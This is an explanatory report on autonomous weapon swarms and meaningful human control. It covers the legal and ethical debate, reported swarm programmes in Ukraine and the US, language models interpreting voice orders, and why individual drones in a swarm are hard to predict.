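# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapon swarms and the ethical AI principles of militaries

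## What is an autonomous weapon swarm, and what is the dispute about?

An autonomous weapon swarm is a group of armed drones or other robots that coordinate their actions, so a human directs the group rather than each member. Armed forces are interested in swarms because one operator could direct many cheap machines at once. Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners worry that no human decides what each drone does once the group is in the air. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they gave an expert group two more years to develop an instrument but could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Anews article *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

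### Autonomous weapons and swarms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it excludes a drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, as Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

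Weapons of this kind have existed for years. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the example of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, air defence systems that fire at incoming projectiles. These raised few objections because they work from a fixed position, with the operator close by, against a simple kind of target. The report lists swarms among the newer developments that make it harder for a user to know where an attack will happen and what will trigger it.

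The Geneva experts use a similar definition. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. On its face, that wording could cover a linked group of drones as a single system. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, urged states to keep the characterisation in the group's later draft report and not to narrow it.

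There is no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal together. The experts cited in the study disagree about how many robots make a swarm, with some accepting two and others requiring at least forty.

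The drones in a swarm adjust to one another, which distinguishes a swarm from many drones flown at once, or what *Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) calls a "deluge". If a hundred drones attack an air base at the same moment, each on its own course, shooting down ten does not change what the other ninety do. In a swarm, the remaining drones would take over the work of the lost ten.

Drone light shows fail the same test. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chip company Intel flew 1,218 drones in a choreographed formation, then a world record, but an external computer commanded every drone and none had decision-making autonomy. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli caution that drones in a show may still detect one another to avoid collisions, and that an observer who doesn't know the algorithms can struggle to tell a swarm from a group of drones that merely fly together. The same difficulty applies to military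 demonstrations.

Comparisons of robot swarms with ants and starlings are common and useful up to a point, but animal swarms evolved and have no commander, whereas engineers design a robot swarm and a human gives it a task.

### The forty-drone example

In a hypothetical mission, an operator sends forty armed drones to find and destroy an artillery battery. She limits them to an area five kilometres square, a period of thirty minutes, and one type of target, artillery guns. She does not assign routes or targets to individual drones. The drones divide up the search, share what their sensors detect, and attack.

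Giving a swarm a box instead of a route is realistic. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small unarmed drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. There were none, because the drones worked out their own paths in flight. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box".

The mission involves two kinds of decision that discussions of swarms often treat as one. Allocation is the division of tasks, or of already approved targets, among the drones. Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or person. If the operator had marked six guns on an aerial photograph and ordered the swarm to destroy them, the drones would only allocate, dividing the guns among themselves by criteria such as distance and payload. In this mission, however, the operator has named only a type of target.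 Anything the drones' sensors classify as a gun inside the box becomes a target, so the drones also carry out target selection.

According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair of the Geneva expert group made much the same distinction. He separated a group of targets that military personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system picks the objects. A system that picks from a class, as the forty drones do, still counts as an autonomous weapon.

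### Four ways to coordinate a group

The drones need a way to divide the work. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four, from most to least centralised.

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which sends each drone its task. The planner in the forty-drone mission would divide the 25 square kilometres into plots, assign them, and redirect the nearest armed drones whenever a search drone reported a gun. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the arrangement to air traffic control. Central control makes the swarm's behaviour comparatively easy to predict, and it can produce a good plan quickly. But it needs a lot of communication, and an enemy who destroys the planner may cripple the swarm. Designers can reduce that weakness with a rule of succession, such as having the drone with the lowest tail number take over.

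A hierarchy puts squad leaders between the top and the rest. Four leaders might each direct nine followers in one quarter of the box. Local leaders can react faster than a distant planner and can keep going through a break in communications. But orders take longer to pass down as the group grows, so the method is said to suit small groups best.

In coordination by consensus, the swarm has no leader whose loss could disrupt it. The drones exchange messages and settle on a solution by a vote or an auction. When one of the forty finds a gun, each drone within range could calculate a bid to attack it, based on its distance and remaining fuel, and broadcast that bid to the others. The drone with the best bid takes the job. The messages are short, so weak radio links are enough, but the drones may need several rounds of messages to reach the best answer.

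Emergent coordination needs no direct messages. Each drone reacts to what it observes of its neighbours, as fish do in a school, or to changes that others have made in the environment, as termites do when they build. A rule such as "keep 300 metres from the nearest drone, and turn towards any drone that starts to circle" might spread forty drones across the box and then draw them together over a gun, without anyone having planned the pattern. The drones send each other no messages for an enemy to jam, but their behaviour is harder to foresee. Scharre warns that specific actions in a fully decentralised swarm would not necessarily be predictable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli go further, writing that although engineers know what each robot can do, the conduct of the collective becomes very hard to predict once the robots coordinate in this way.

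Real designs can mix these methods. A swarm might share data by consensus but follow a leader along its route, or a human might make the large decisions while the drones handle spacing and movement among themselves. It is therefore hard to judge how predictable a weapon is just from knowing that it is a swarm.

### The terms of assessment

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the parts and is hard to predict from the parts alone. Claims about a swarm must therefore distinguish between two levels. The unit level is the behaviour of one drone, such as where drone 17 flies, what it classifies as a gun, and whether it fires. The swarm level is the behaviour and effects of the whole group, such as how many guns the forty drones destroy and what else they hit.

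Predictability is how well someone can foresee a system's behaviour or effects in given circumstances. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. A system can have one without the other. A drone whose motor always fails after twenty minutes is predictable, but it is useless for a thirty-minute mission. A swarm that destroys the guns in nearly every trial but takes a different course each time is reliable, though its course is hard to predict. Roff and Richard Moyes point out in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that predictable outcomes depend on understanding or controlling the setting in which a technology operates, and not on the machine alone. Good results on an empty test range are therefore weak evidence of how a swarm will perform in an area that contains villages.

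Three further terms concern what people can learn about a system, often after something has gone wrong, as it would if one of the forty drones struck a tractor. Traceability is how far investigators can reconstruct the system's data, design and decisions, perhaps from a log showing that drone 17 classified the tractor as a gun at 2:06. Explainability is how far anyone can give the reasons for that classification in terms that users or investigators understand. Transparency is how far people entitled to information about the system can get it, and it would fail if the army withheld the log from the investigators.

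Official usage is looser. NATO's principles cover both explainability and traceability with one promise that applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Daniel Trusilo quotes them in the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a 2022 series from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Roff and Moyes use "transparency" to mean the ability to question a system about its goals and reasoning, which is closer to explainability.

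### The law of war and "meaningful human control"

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, already applies to swarms. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. These duties fall on people, so it matters what the operator knows and can influence when she launches the forty drones.

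The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (April 2013), by the British campaign group Article 36. The group was responding to a Ministry of Defence paper that considered it potentially lawful for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors. The government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 wanted to know what the promise meant, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It said that operators and planners should have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing any specific object as a target, and the likely effects. It also said that a human should start the attack by a positive action, and that those responsible should be accountable for the outcome.

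This standard is awkward to apply to the forty drones. The operator starts the mission by a positive action, but at launch she cannot know why a drone will pick out one specific object. She also sets only the parameters of the mission, which Article 36 held is not sufficient control. Article 36 did accept that one attack may include several target objects, but it held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. Whether the operator has meaningful control therefore depends largely on whether forty drones in a box for half an hour count as one attack or many.

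People still disagree about what "meaningful human control" means. UNIDIR observed that the phrase soon circulated without the words "over individual attacks", so some readers took it to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over their critical functions. Roff and Moyes say the phrase was deliberately left open so that states could start talking, and they expect the line between enough control and too little to be a political choice. Drafts in Geneva have used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for a similar idea.

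### The dispute

Critics hold that a commander who cannot predict what each drone will do does not control the weapon and cannot explain its behaviour. Defenders reply that the behaviour of the whole group matters, and that it can be predictable even when individual drones are not. In their view, an operator may not know which drone will hit the third gun, yet have good grounds from testing to expect that the swarm will destroy the guns and strike nothing outside the box. Trusilo regards both positions as valid, depending on the level of assessment, so much of the dispute is about which level to choose, though that choice cannot settle everything. Kayser and Pletsch, who want a treaty, ask that users be able to foresee an attack's effects on the target and whatever is near it, and to explain those effects afterwards. A swarm might conceivably pass that test even if nobody could foresee any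 drone's flight path. But the defenders' claim needs evidence for each design, since emergent coordination may make the group itself unpredictable. Assessing only the swarm can also overlook what a single drone did. If the forty drones destroy every gun and one of them also hits the tractor, the mission has succeeded on the operator's terms, but an investigator still has to find out why that drone fired.

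## Which military swarms exist, and what do they decide without a human?

The best-described swarm used in combat is Ukrainian and usually consists of three drones. Far more states are interested in swarms than are known to use them. At least eleven had announced military research programmes by 2021, according to *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025).

In 1998 the US Air Force announced the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a swarm of small munitions that would circle over an area before attacking, but it ended the project after a few years and several test flights. In 2014 the US Navy began LOCUST, a programme to fire swarming drones from a tube. Hälterlein traces much of the interest in swarms to John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They imagined small units that would converge on a target from several directions,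 scatter, and regroup for another strike. Such a group does not depend on any one member and can operate over weak radio links.

For years, drones could not carry much computing power, Robert Tollast explains in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. In experiments at MIT in 2006, which each took weeks to plan, a computer on the ground fed data to a handful of drones. By 2015, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School could control fifty drones from one ground station, though the drones still did little computing of their own. Nvidia then released a processor small enough for a drone to carry. In late 2016, the US military used it in a demonstration of Perdix, the unarmed swarm whose planners had to work with areas instead of routes.

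### Ukraine's three-drone swarms

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that links drones of different types into a group. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, calls a group a swarm only if every drone knows everything about the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure.

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a common mission in which one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a Russian trench. The report is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. An operator assigns the drones an area to search and gives a command to attack once they have found a Russian position. The reconnaissance drone plans the bombers' route, and the drones then decide among themselves which one releases its bombs and when. A Ukrainian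 officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the technology more than a hundred times.

The officer typically flies three drones, and other units have flown up to eight. Swarmer had tested 25 and was preparing to test 100, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later to strike soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The drones once overloaded their own network by exchanging too much information, which suggests that they coordinate by sending messages and not only by watching one another.

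The newspaper's wording is less clear about who selects the target, and it fits two arrangements. In the first, the operator gives the command to engage after the reconnaissance drone has found a trench and she has seen it. A human then selects the target, and the drones only divide up the attack and time it. In the second, she gives the command at the start, as a standing order to attack any enemy position in the zone. The software then selects the target, and the three drones together form an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

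Swarmer's statements suggest that a human decides whether to strike after the target has been found. Its founders say in Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* that the software suggests the best way to reach a target, while a human makes the final decision to strike. Militarnyi's *Drone swarm technology is being developed in Ukraine*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a system called Styx in which the operator would select the target and authorise its destruction. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* also cites Swarmer as saying that humans approve strikes. The agreement among these outlets is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely at least partly on the company. Swarmer sells the software and has an interest in presenting it as safe, and Styx was still in development when Militarnyi described it. An independent record of when the operator gave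 the order on a real mission would be stronger evidence.

Sources disagree about how widely Ukraine uses drone swarms. Kupriienko said in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with his company's software, but that figure does not show how many involved several drones coordinating with one another. Analysts cited by SAN consider Ukraine's use of swarming the first known routine use in combat, though on a small scale. Tollast writes that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. By swarms he means groups that respond collectively and autonomously to new situations, and he thinks "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better. Both accounts could be right if a few units routinely fly three drones together in a war that uses up enormous numbers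 of drones.

Larger Ukrainian and Russian attacks are not clear evidence of swarming. In Operation Spiderweb, in 2025, Ukraine sent 117 partially autonomous drones against Russian strategic bombers. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like" and mentions autopilot and machine-vision software, which a drone can use without coordinating with others. Russia launches hundreds of drones in a single attack, which news reports often call a swarm too. Tollast cites evidence that these salvos are less efficient than smaller ones because Russia lacks software to plan the drones' attacks together.

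### American purchases and prototypes

The United States is buying far more drones than Ukraine's swarms contain, but their number alone does not make them a swarm. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced the winners of a contest in its Drone Dominance Program and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

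The Pentagon is using a separate contest to find software that can command such fleets. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes the contest as a move beyond buying drones in bulk to commanding them as groups. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, one of the sponsors, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, partly continues Replicator, a Biden administration initiative to produce thousands of autonomous single-use drones.

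The contest opened in January 2026 with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, asked for an "orchestrator", a layer of software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a fleet, whatever company made the vehicles (DIU, 2026). The rounds get increasingly difficult, and competitors who fail one drop out. The first round involves only software and later ones use real vehicles, according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Further rounds call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally for "launch to termination".

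The last phrase presumably covers a whole mission, including any attack, but does not specify who approves a strike. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" in the launch announcement and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. An operator could meet that condition by watching a well-designed screen while the software selected targets, so Donovan's statement does not commit the Pentagon to having a human approve each attack.

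The contest was meant to last six months. In November 2026 the Pentagon reported progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators had tested the entries live and that the Pentagon planned to publish the results when the contest ended. Until it does, the official claims about the software come from the Pentagon, which is paying for it.

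### The Emirates, Israel and China

The Emirati company Halcon advertises a swarm called Hunter 2-S, in which several drones coordinate with one another. Trusilo uses it as an example in the Lieber Institute series and expects it to behave in innovative and therefore unpredictable ways in a real deployment. He relies on Halcon's description of the product, so his example does not establish how the drones behave or whether any army has used them.

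Israel reportedly used a swarm in Gaza in 2021, before the Ukrainian missions. China has shown large groups of drones in public. Tollast points out that people imagining Chinese swarms attacking Taiwan sometimes draw on drone light shows, but this isn't evidence that China lacks military swarms.

In the table, a dash leaves a detail open. It does not mean that no answer exists.

| Case | Number of drones | How they coordinate | What the software decides | Who approves a strike | Status and origin of the claim |
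|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine | Usually 3, up to 8 in combat; 25 in tests | They exchange data and have no leader | The route, which drone drops its bombs, and when | A human, according to the maker; possibly before anyone has seen the target | In combat; maker and a Ukrainian officer |
| Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine | 117 | — | Some flight and image-recognition functions | — | Used in 2025; independent analyst at RUSI |
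| Perdix, United States | 103 | They adjust their paths to one another | Flight paths | Nobody, as the drones carry no weapons | Demonstrated in 2016; US military |
| Orchestrator contest, United States | — | — | How to turn a commander's order into tasks for vehicles | — | Prototypes in live tests; Pentagon |
| Drone Dominance, United States | About 60,000 | — | — | — | Planned purchase; Pentagon, as reported by Harper |
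| Hunter 2-S, United Arab Emirates | — | They coordinate with one another | — | — | Advertised; maker, as cited in the Lieber Institute series |
| Israeli swarm in Gaza | — | — | — | — | Reported use in 2021; origin — |
| Chinese demonstrations | — | — | — | — | Shown in public; origin — |

Only the Ukrainian row has both a described method of coordination and reported strikes, and its evidence for human approval comes mainly from the maker. This is too little evidence to conclude that military swarms in general keep a human in charge of each strike.

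### Orders in plain language

The American contest also tests whether commanders can direct a swarm by talking to it. Donovan wants them to state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities, without clicking through menus or programming behaviours. Some companies propose using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to interpret the commands.

Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times describes one such bid, led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition. A commander would speak an order, and a model from OpenAI would translate it into digital instructions. Software from another company, Noda AI, would then control the drones. Two people familiar with the plan said that OpenAI's model would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. A spokesperson for OpenAI confirmed that two of its partners had included the company's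 open-source model in their bids, and described OpenAI's involvement as cursory. This is good evidence that bidders proposed using language models, but a bid does not show that the system works or that soldiers have used it.

The limits on OpenAI's model are more reassuring for some orders than for others. The Pentagon's example, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", gives groups of unmanned boats a distance and a direction, so a translation program has little to interpret. An order that states a desired effect leaves much more open. Suppose the operator of the forty drones says, "Destroy the guns threatening the bridge, but keep clear of the village." Someone or something has to decide which guns threaten the bridge and how far away counts as "clear". If the language model translates the order into a search area and a distance from the nearest house, it affects which objects the drones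 may attack, even though it has no formal authority over targeting.

Language models can also produce false output that sounds reliable. Several people familiar with the contest worried about a model turning speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop, and some defence officials wanted to restrict generative AI to translation. As a safeguard, the system could show the operator the resulting box on a map before launch. She could then catch a boundary on the wrong side of the river, but if hurried, she might approve the map without studying it.

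The contest has also divided technology companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI entered it, The Decoder reports. Google's proposal succeeded, but the company withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

### Why the groups are small

The Ukrainian case suggests practical reasons for small groups. Every additional drone adds messages to the network, and Swarmer has already had to deal with overload. The company says it can technically launch 100 drones, but its founders told Mind.ua that teaching drones to communicate was the main challenge. Swarm drones also cost more than ordinary ones, which matters to an army that expects to lose many of them. For bombing a trench, at least, three drones are enough.

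A small group also makes it easier to keep human approval. Three drones looking for one position require perhaps one decision about a target, and a trench won't move while the operator checks the image. Forty drones that found six guns and a dozen doubtful objects would give the operator far more to decide. But the number of drones doesn't by itself determine how much a human decides. An operator could approve one target for a hundred drones, or let three drones attack anything they found.

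### What pushes armies to remove human approval

Jamming most directly threatens human approval, because an operator cannot approve a strike if her radio link has failed. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the drones in a swarm are less vulnerable to enemy signals because they coordinate over short distances. They could therefore stay in contact with each other after losing contact with their operator. The swarm's designers must decide in advance whether the drones would then return, wait for contact, or continue under their last order and attack.

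Approval often requires sending video as well as a yes or no, and video needs a better link. Tollast reports that high-definition video can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, so armies may need other drones to relay it. Fibre-optic cables avoid jamming, but Sam Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, told Defense One that damage to a cable can disable a ground robot.

Drones can respond to jamming without attacking autonomously. Tollast describes drones that change their route or return to the operator when they meet electronic interference. An army that chooses to let jammed drones attack autonomously gives up human approval to save the mission.

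Armies also want to act faster. Defense One presents Swarmer's technology as a step towards swarms that detect targets and plan operations faster than a human could, and Donovan wants effects at "increased speed and tempo". The case for removing human approval is stronger for a moving vehicle than for a trench, because the vehicle may disappear while the operator looks at a picture. But much of the gain in speed can come from allocating tasks faster, which does not require the software to select targets. In the trench mission, the drones work out the route, which bomber to use and when to release, and a human could still decide whether to attack the trench at all.

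A shortage of operators pushes in the same direction, though less directly. Kupriienko says Swarmer's software cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three (a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator). The Pentagon wants any servicemember to be able to give drones orders in plain English, so that it does not need a specially trained pilot for each one, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. The British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators, and Tollast thinks software that lets one operator run many drones could multiply its force. He adds that operators depend on drivers, communications specialists and people who assemble bombs, so better software would not remove the whole shortage.

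Swarms can also reduce the need for pilots without removing human approval, since one person can approve each target for a dozen drones without steering them. But if the drones find targets faster than she can judge them, the army must slow the swarm down, add people to check targets, or let the software attack without human approval. Adding people will be hard for a force that bought swarms because it was short of them.

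## Why is it hard to predict what one drone in a swarm will do?

A drone in a swarm reacts to its neighbours, and they react to it. Predicting where it will be in ten minutes therefore means predicting where the others will be too, and small errors can grow. Designers sometimes deliberately add randomness to the drones' behaviour. In combat, faulty sensors, broken radio links and enemy action also make prediction harder.

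### Three rules for a flock

The classic example comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, animated a flock of birds without scripting a path for each one. Each simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby boids, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. No boid leads, and each responds mainly to those around it, yet the boids gather into a flock, turn together, and split up to pass an obstacle.

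Each rule produces a proposed acceleration in some direction. Reynolds first averaged the proposals, but opposite ones largely cancelled out, so a boid could fly straight into a wall. He then limited each boid's total acceleration and allocated it to the rules in order of priority. A boid about to hit a neighbour may use all of it to get out of the way, leaving none for staying with the group.

Under such rules, a slight difference in timing can change where a drone goes. Suppose the forty drones in the artillery mission follow these rules as they approach a hill. If drone 17 arrives beside drones turning left, it turns left too. But if it has just swerved to avoid drone 16, it may be closer to drones turning right and end up searching the other side of the hill. The rules allow both paths because they only require the drone to stay near its neighbours.

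A swarm can be hard to predict even when its rules involve no chance. Reynolds randomised the boids' starting positions and speeds, but he called the rest of the model "completely deterministic and repeatable". He had written the rules himself and still did not know how a run would turn out. He also observed that a flock left alone tends to settle into a steady state, and that obstacles make its motion look more complex. A flocking swarm may therefore be at its most predictable on an empty test range.

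### How a small difference grows

Even in a group of three, a small difference in position can change which way one member goes. In *Numerical modeling of flocking dynamics with topological interactions*, Menci, Paul and colleagues (2025) simulated three animals or robots on a line, with the left one moving left, the right one moving right and the middle one at rest. Each adjusts its velocity to match that of its nearest neighbour, so if the middle one starts slightly off centre, it follows whichever neighbour is closer. If it starts at the exact centre, the equations have at least two solutions, and the researchers had to pick its nearest neighbour by hand. Their choice changed the group's final velocity.

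Another simulation had a hundred members, with two groups of 45 moving apart and ten members at rest between them. The ten joined whichever group was nearer. This result is less striking because the small group's two starting positions differed by about a quarter of the distance between the large groups, which an operator could easily measure.

Bhattacharya and Chakraborty (2015), in *Flocking at the edge of chaos*, calculated how fast much smaller differences grow. They simulated a flock of 512 members without random noise. Each member responded to up to six neighbours, three on the side towards the flock's centre and three on the other. Suppose member A flies steadily with B, C and D as its neighbours on the inner side. If D drifts slightly across the line between A's two sides, E takes its place. E pulls on A more strongly and from another direction, which tends to move A and D further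 apart, so the old arrangement does not return.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this kind of growth. If two runs start with a small difference d₀, the difference after time t is roughly d₀e^(λt), so it grows whenever λ is positive. The largest exponent for this flock was 0.28, where one unit of time is how long a member takes to fly the preferred distance between neighbours. The exponent fell to 0.08 when members responded to up to ten neighbours, because changing one of ten neighbours has less effect.

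If drones behaved like this flock while keeping 300 metres apart and flying at 20 metres per second, one unit of time would last 15 seconds. A difference of one metre would grow to 300 metres in about five minutes with six neighbours, and in about eighteen minutes with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because the model represents animals and the formula holds only while the difference is small. A drone that steers by satellite navigation to an assigned plot would also correct many deviations. But if the forty drones relied on flocking rules alone, the operator might not be able to predict where drone 17 would be at the end of her thirty-minute mission, even with a perfect copy of their software.

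The simulated flock stayed together and well aligned throughout. Results like this lead defenders of swarms to focus on the group's behavior.

### Bidding for tasks

Armed drones also have to divide up their work. One way is to hold an auction, in which the best bidder takes the job. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on drone swarms with limited communications, describes auctions as a mainstream method.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a simple auction in which robots bid for targets based on distance. Each robot keeps its own table of the highest bid it has recorded for each target. It bids only on targets where it can beat the recorded bid, then sends the change to the other robots, which update their tables if the new bid is higher. A fixed rule breaks ties. A robot that learns it has lost its target drops it and may bid again later.

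This procedure is not random, so the same positions and messages produce the same winner. But a small difference in position can change which drone wins. Suppose drone 17 is 900 metres from a gun and drone 22 is 920 metres away, so drone 17 wins. If a gust had delayed drone 17 by two seconds while it was flying at 20 metres per second, it would have been 940 metres away and drone 22 would have won.

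Losing one auction can also change the rest of a drone's flight. In a more elaborate version of the auction, each drone bids for several targets in the order it would visit them. Suppose drone 17 plans to inspect three suspected guns, A, B and C. If another drone outbids it for A, drone 17 also gives up B and C, because it calculated those bids assuming it would be coming from A. Other drones can then take B and C, which changes their routes as well. *Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-TemporalMulti-Task Allocation* (2020) describes the same problem for drones guarding an area, where losing one task cancels a drone's entire planned path. Designers can avoid this by letting each drone hold only one task at a time. The drones in *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024) bid this way, though their designers' aim was to stop them moving from building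 to building.

An auction also needs messages to arrive. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that drones with different information may produce conflicting allocations, although most auction methods can resolve them. But *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) notes that methods based on consensus have no upper limit on the time they take to reach agreement, and cannot reach it while the network is divided. If a ridge cut the forty drones into two groups, each group might send a drone to the same gun.

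### Dividing work by chance

Identical drones with identical rules may all do the same thing at once. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) explains that programmers prevent this by building some randomness into each drone. Suppose ten armed drones detect the same gun, and each has a one-in-five chance of attacking it. On average two will attack, though about one time in nine none will. The designer knows these odds but can't predict which drones will attack.

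Some researchers do not try to predict what an individual robot will do. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes Martinoli and co-workers' method, which represents each robot as a series of random events instead of calculating its exact path. An army may also want some randomness, because a drone is harder to intercept if the enemy cannot foresee its route.

### Behaviour that drones learn together

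Engineers can also use training to produce the rules. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many simulated drones practise a mission together, and software adjusts their control programs to raise a score, such as the number of guns found. The finished program, called a policy, turns what a drone senses into an action. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that engineers cannot simply read as rules.

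Training many drones at once makes each one harder to predict, because what works for one drone depends on what the others do, and the others are still changing. One training run might produce drones that spread out early, and another might produce drones that search in pairs and score just as well, without anyone having programmed either behavior.

In a related experiment, *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) used simulated evolution to select robots that predicted their own sensor readings well, without rewarding any particular formation. The researchers ran it fifty times. On a crowded grid, most robots bunched together. With more space, they could spread out in patterns, although some patterns, such as swirls and triangular lattices, remained rare. Simulated robots on a grid are very different from drones in combat, but the experiment shows that training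 conditions can shape behaviour nobody specified. An army that trained forty drones together would therefore have reason to check how the remaining twenty-five behave after fifteen have been shot down.

### Route, allocation and target selection

These mechanisms can make it hard to predict a drone's route, how approved targets are divided among the drones, and which targets are selected in the first place. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list flight paths, task distribution and target identification among the functions for which a swarm relies on algorithms. A designer can still fix one of these in advance and leave another to the algorithms.

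In the forty-drone mission, the operator may not know whether drone 17 will search the western or eastern edge of the box. This uncertainty matters little by itself, as long as the drone stays inside the box and does not crash into a house.

If she has marked the six guns herself, the swarm adds uncertainty only about which drone will attack which gun. The third gun may be hit by drone 17 or drone 22, but she chose it as a target in both cases. Which drone attacks could still affect civilians, for example if one of them approaches over a village or carries a larger charge.

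If the software selects the targets, a drone might attack a tractor that no human has considered, which is much more serious than a change of route or a swap between two drones.

The three affect one another. A drone's route determines which objects its sensors detect, from what angle and in what light. A tractor that is easy to recognise from the side might look like a gun from the front. If the software selects targets, a gust of wind or a metre's difference at launch could therefore decide whether any drone attacks the tractor. If the drones may attack only the six guns the operator has marked, the same gust changes only which drone hits which gun, unless a drone mistakes the tractor for one of the six.

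An operator who cannot foresee the drones' routes and allocation may still have decided everything that the swarm will attack, which weakens the critics' argument. But the argument is stronger if she has left target selection to the software, because her ignorance of the routes can then do harm.

### What more testing can reduce

Testing helps most with sensor error. Engineers can fly drones over guns, tractors and farm sheds in rain and dust, and count the mistakes. The tests have to be realistic, but Verbruggen found in 2019 that most took place in simulations or tightly controlled laboratories, without the noise that makes emergent behaviour unpredictable. Ukraine has since used swarms in combat, mostly with three drones each.

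Testing single drones is not enough, because one drone's mistake can spread. If the drones turn towards any neighbour that starts to circle, a drone that circles over a tractor by mistake will attract others. Verbruggen argues more generally that engineers can check that every unit works as specified and still not have verified how the group behaves.

Engineers can test for lost communications by cutting links on purpose. According to *CC-OPI*, standard auction methods perform substantially worse once communication falls below a certain level. Tests can help find that level for a particular swarm, but they cannot cover every case. Three drones have three links between them, and if each link either works or fails, there are eight possible combinations. Forty drones have 780 links, and the number of combinations has 235 digits. Verbruggen calls this kind of growth the "state space explosion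 problem". Engineers have to test a sample and hope that it includes the dangerous cases. Verbruggen does not consider verification fundamentally impossible, however, and notes that researchers are working on it.

More varied tests can reveal unwanted learned behaviour before a real mission, but they give less assurance about conditions unlike any in training or testing.

When a swarm is sensitive to its starting conditions, repeated test flights show how widely the results vary, but they do not let an operator predict the next flight. To do that, she would have to know every drone's position and every gust of wind more precisely than she can measure them. Changing the design, such as by having each drone respond to more neighbours or by assigning fixed search plots, may help more than further tests.

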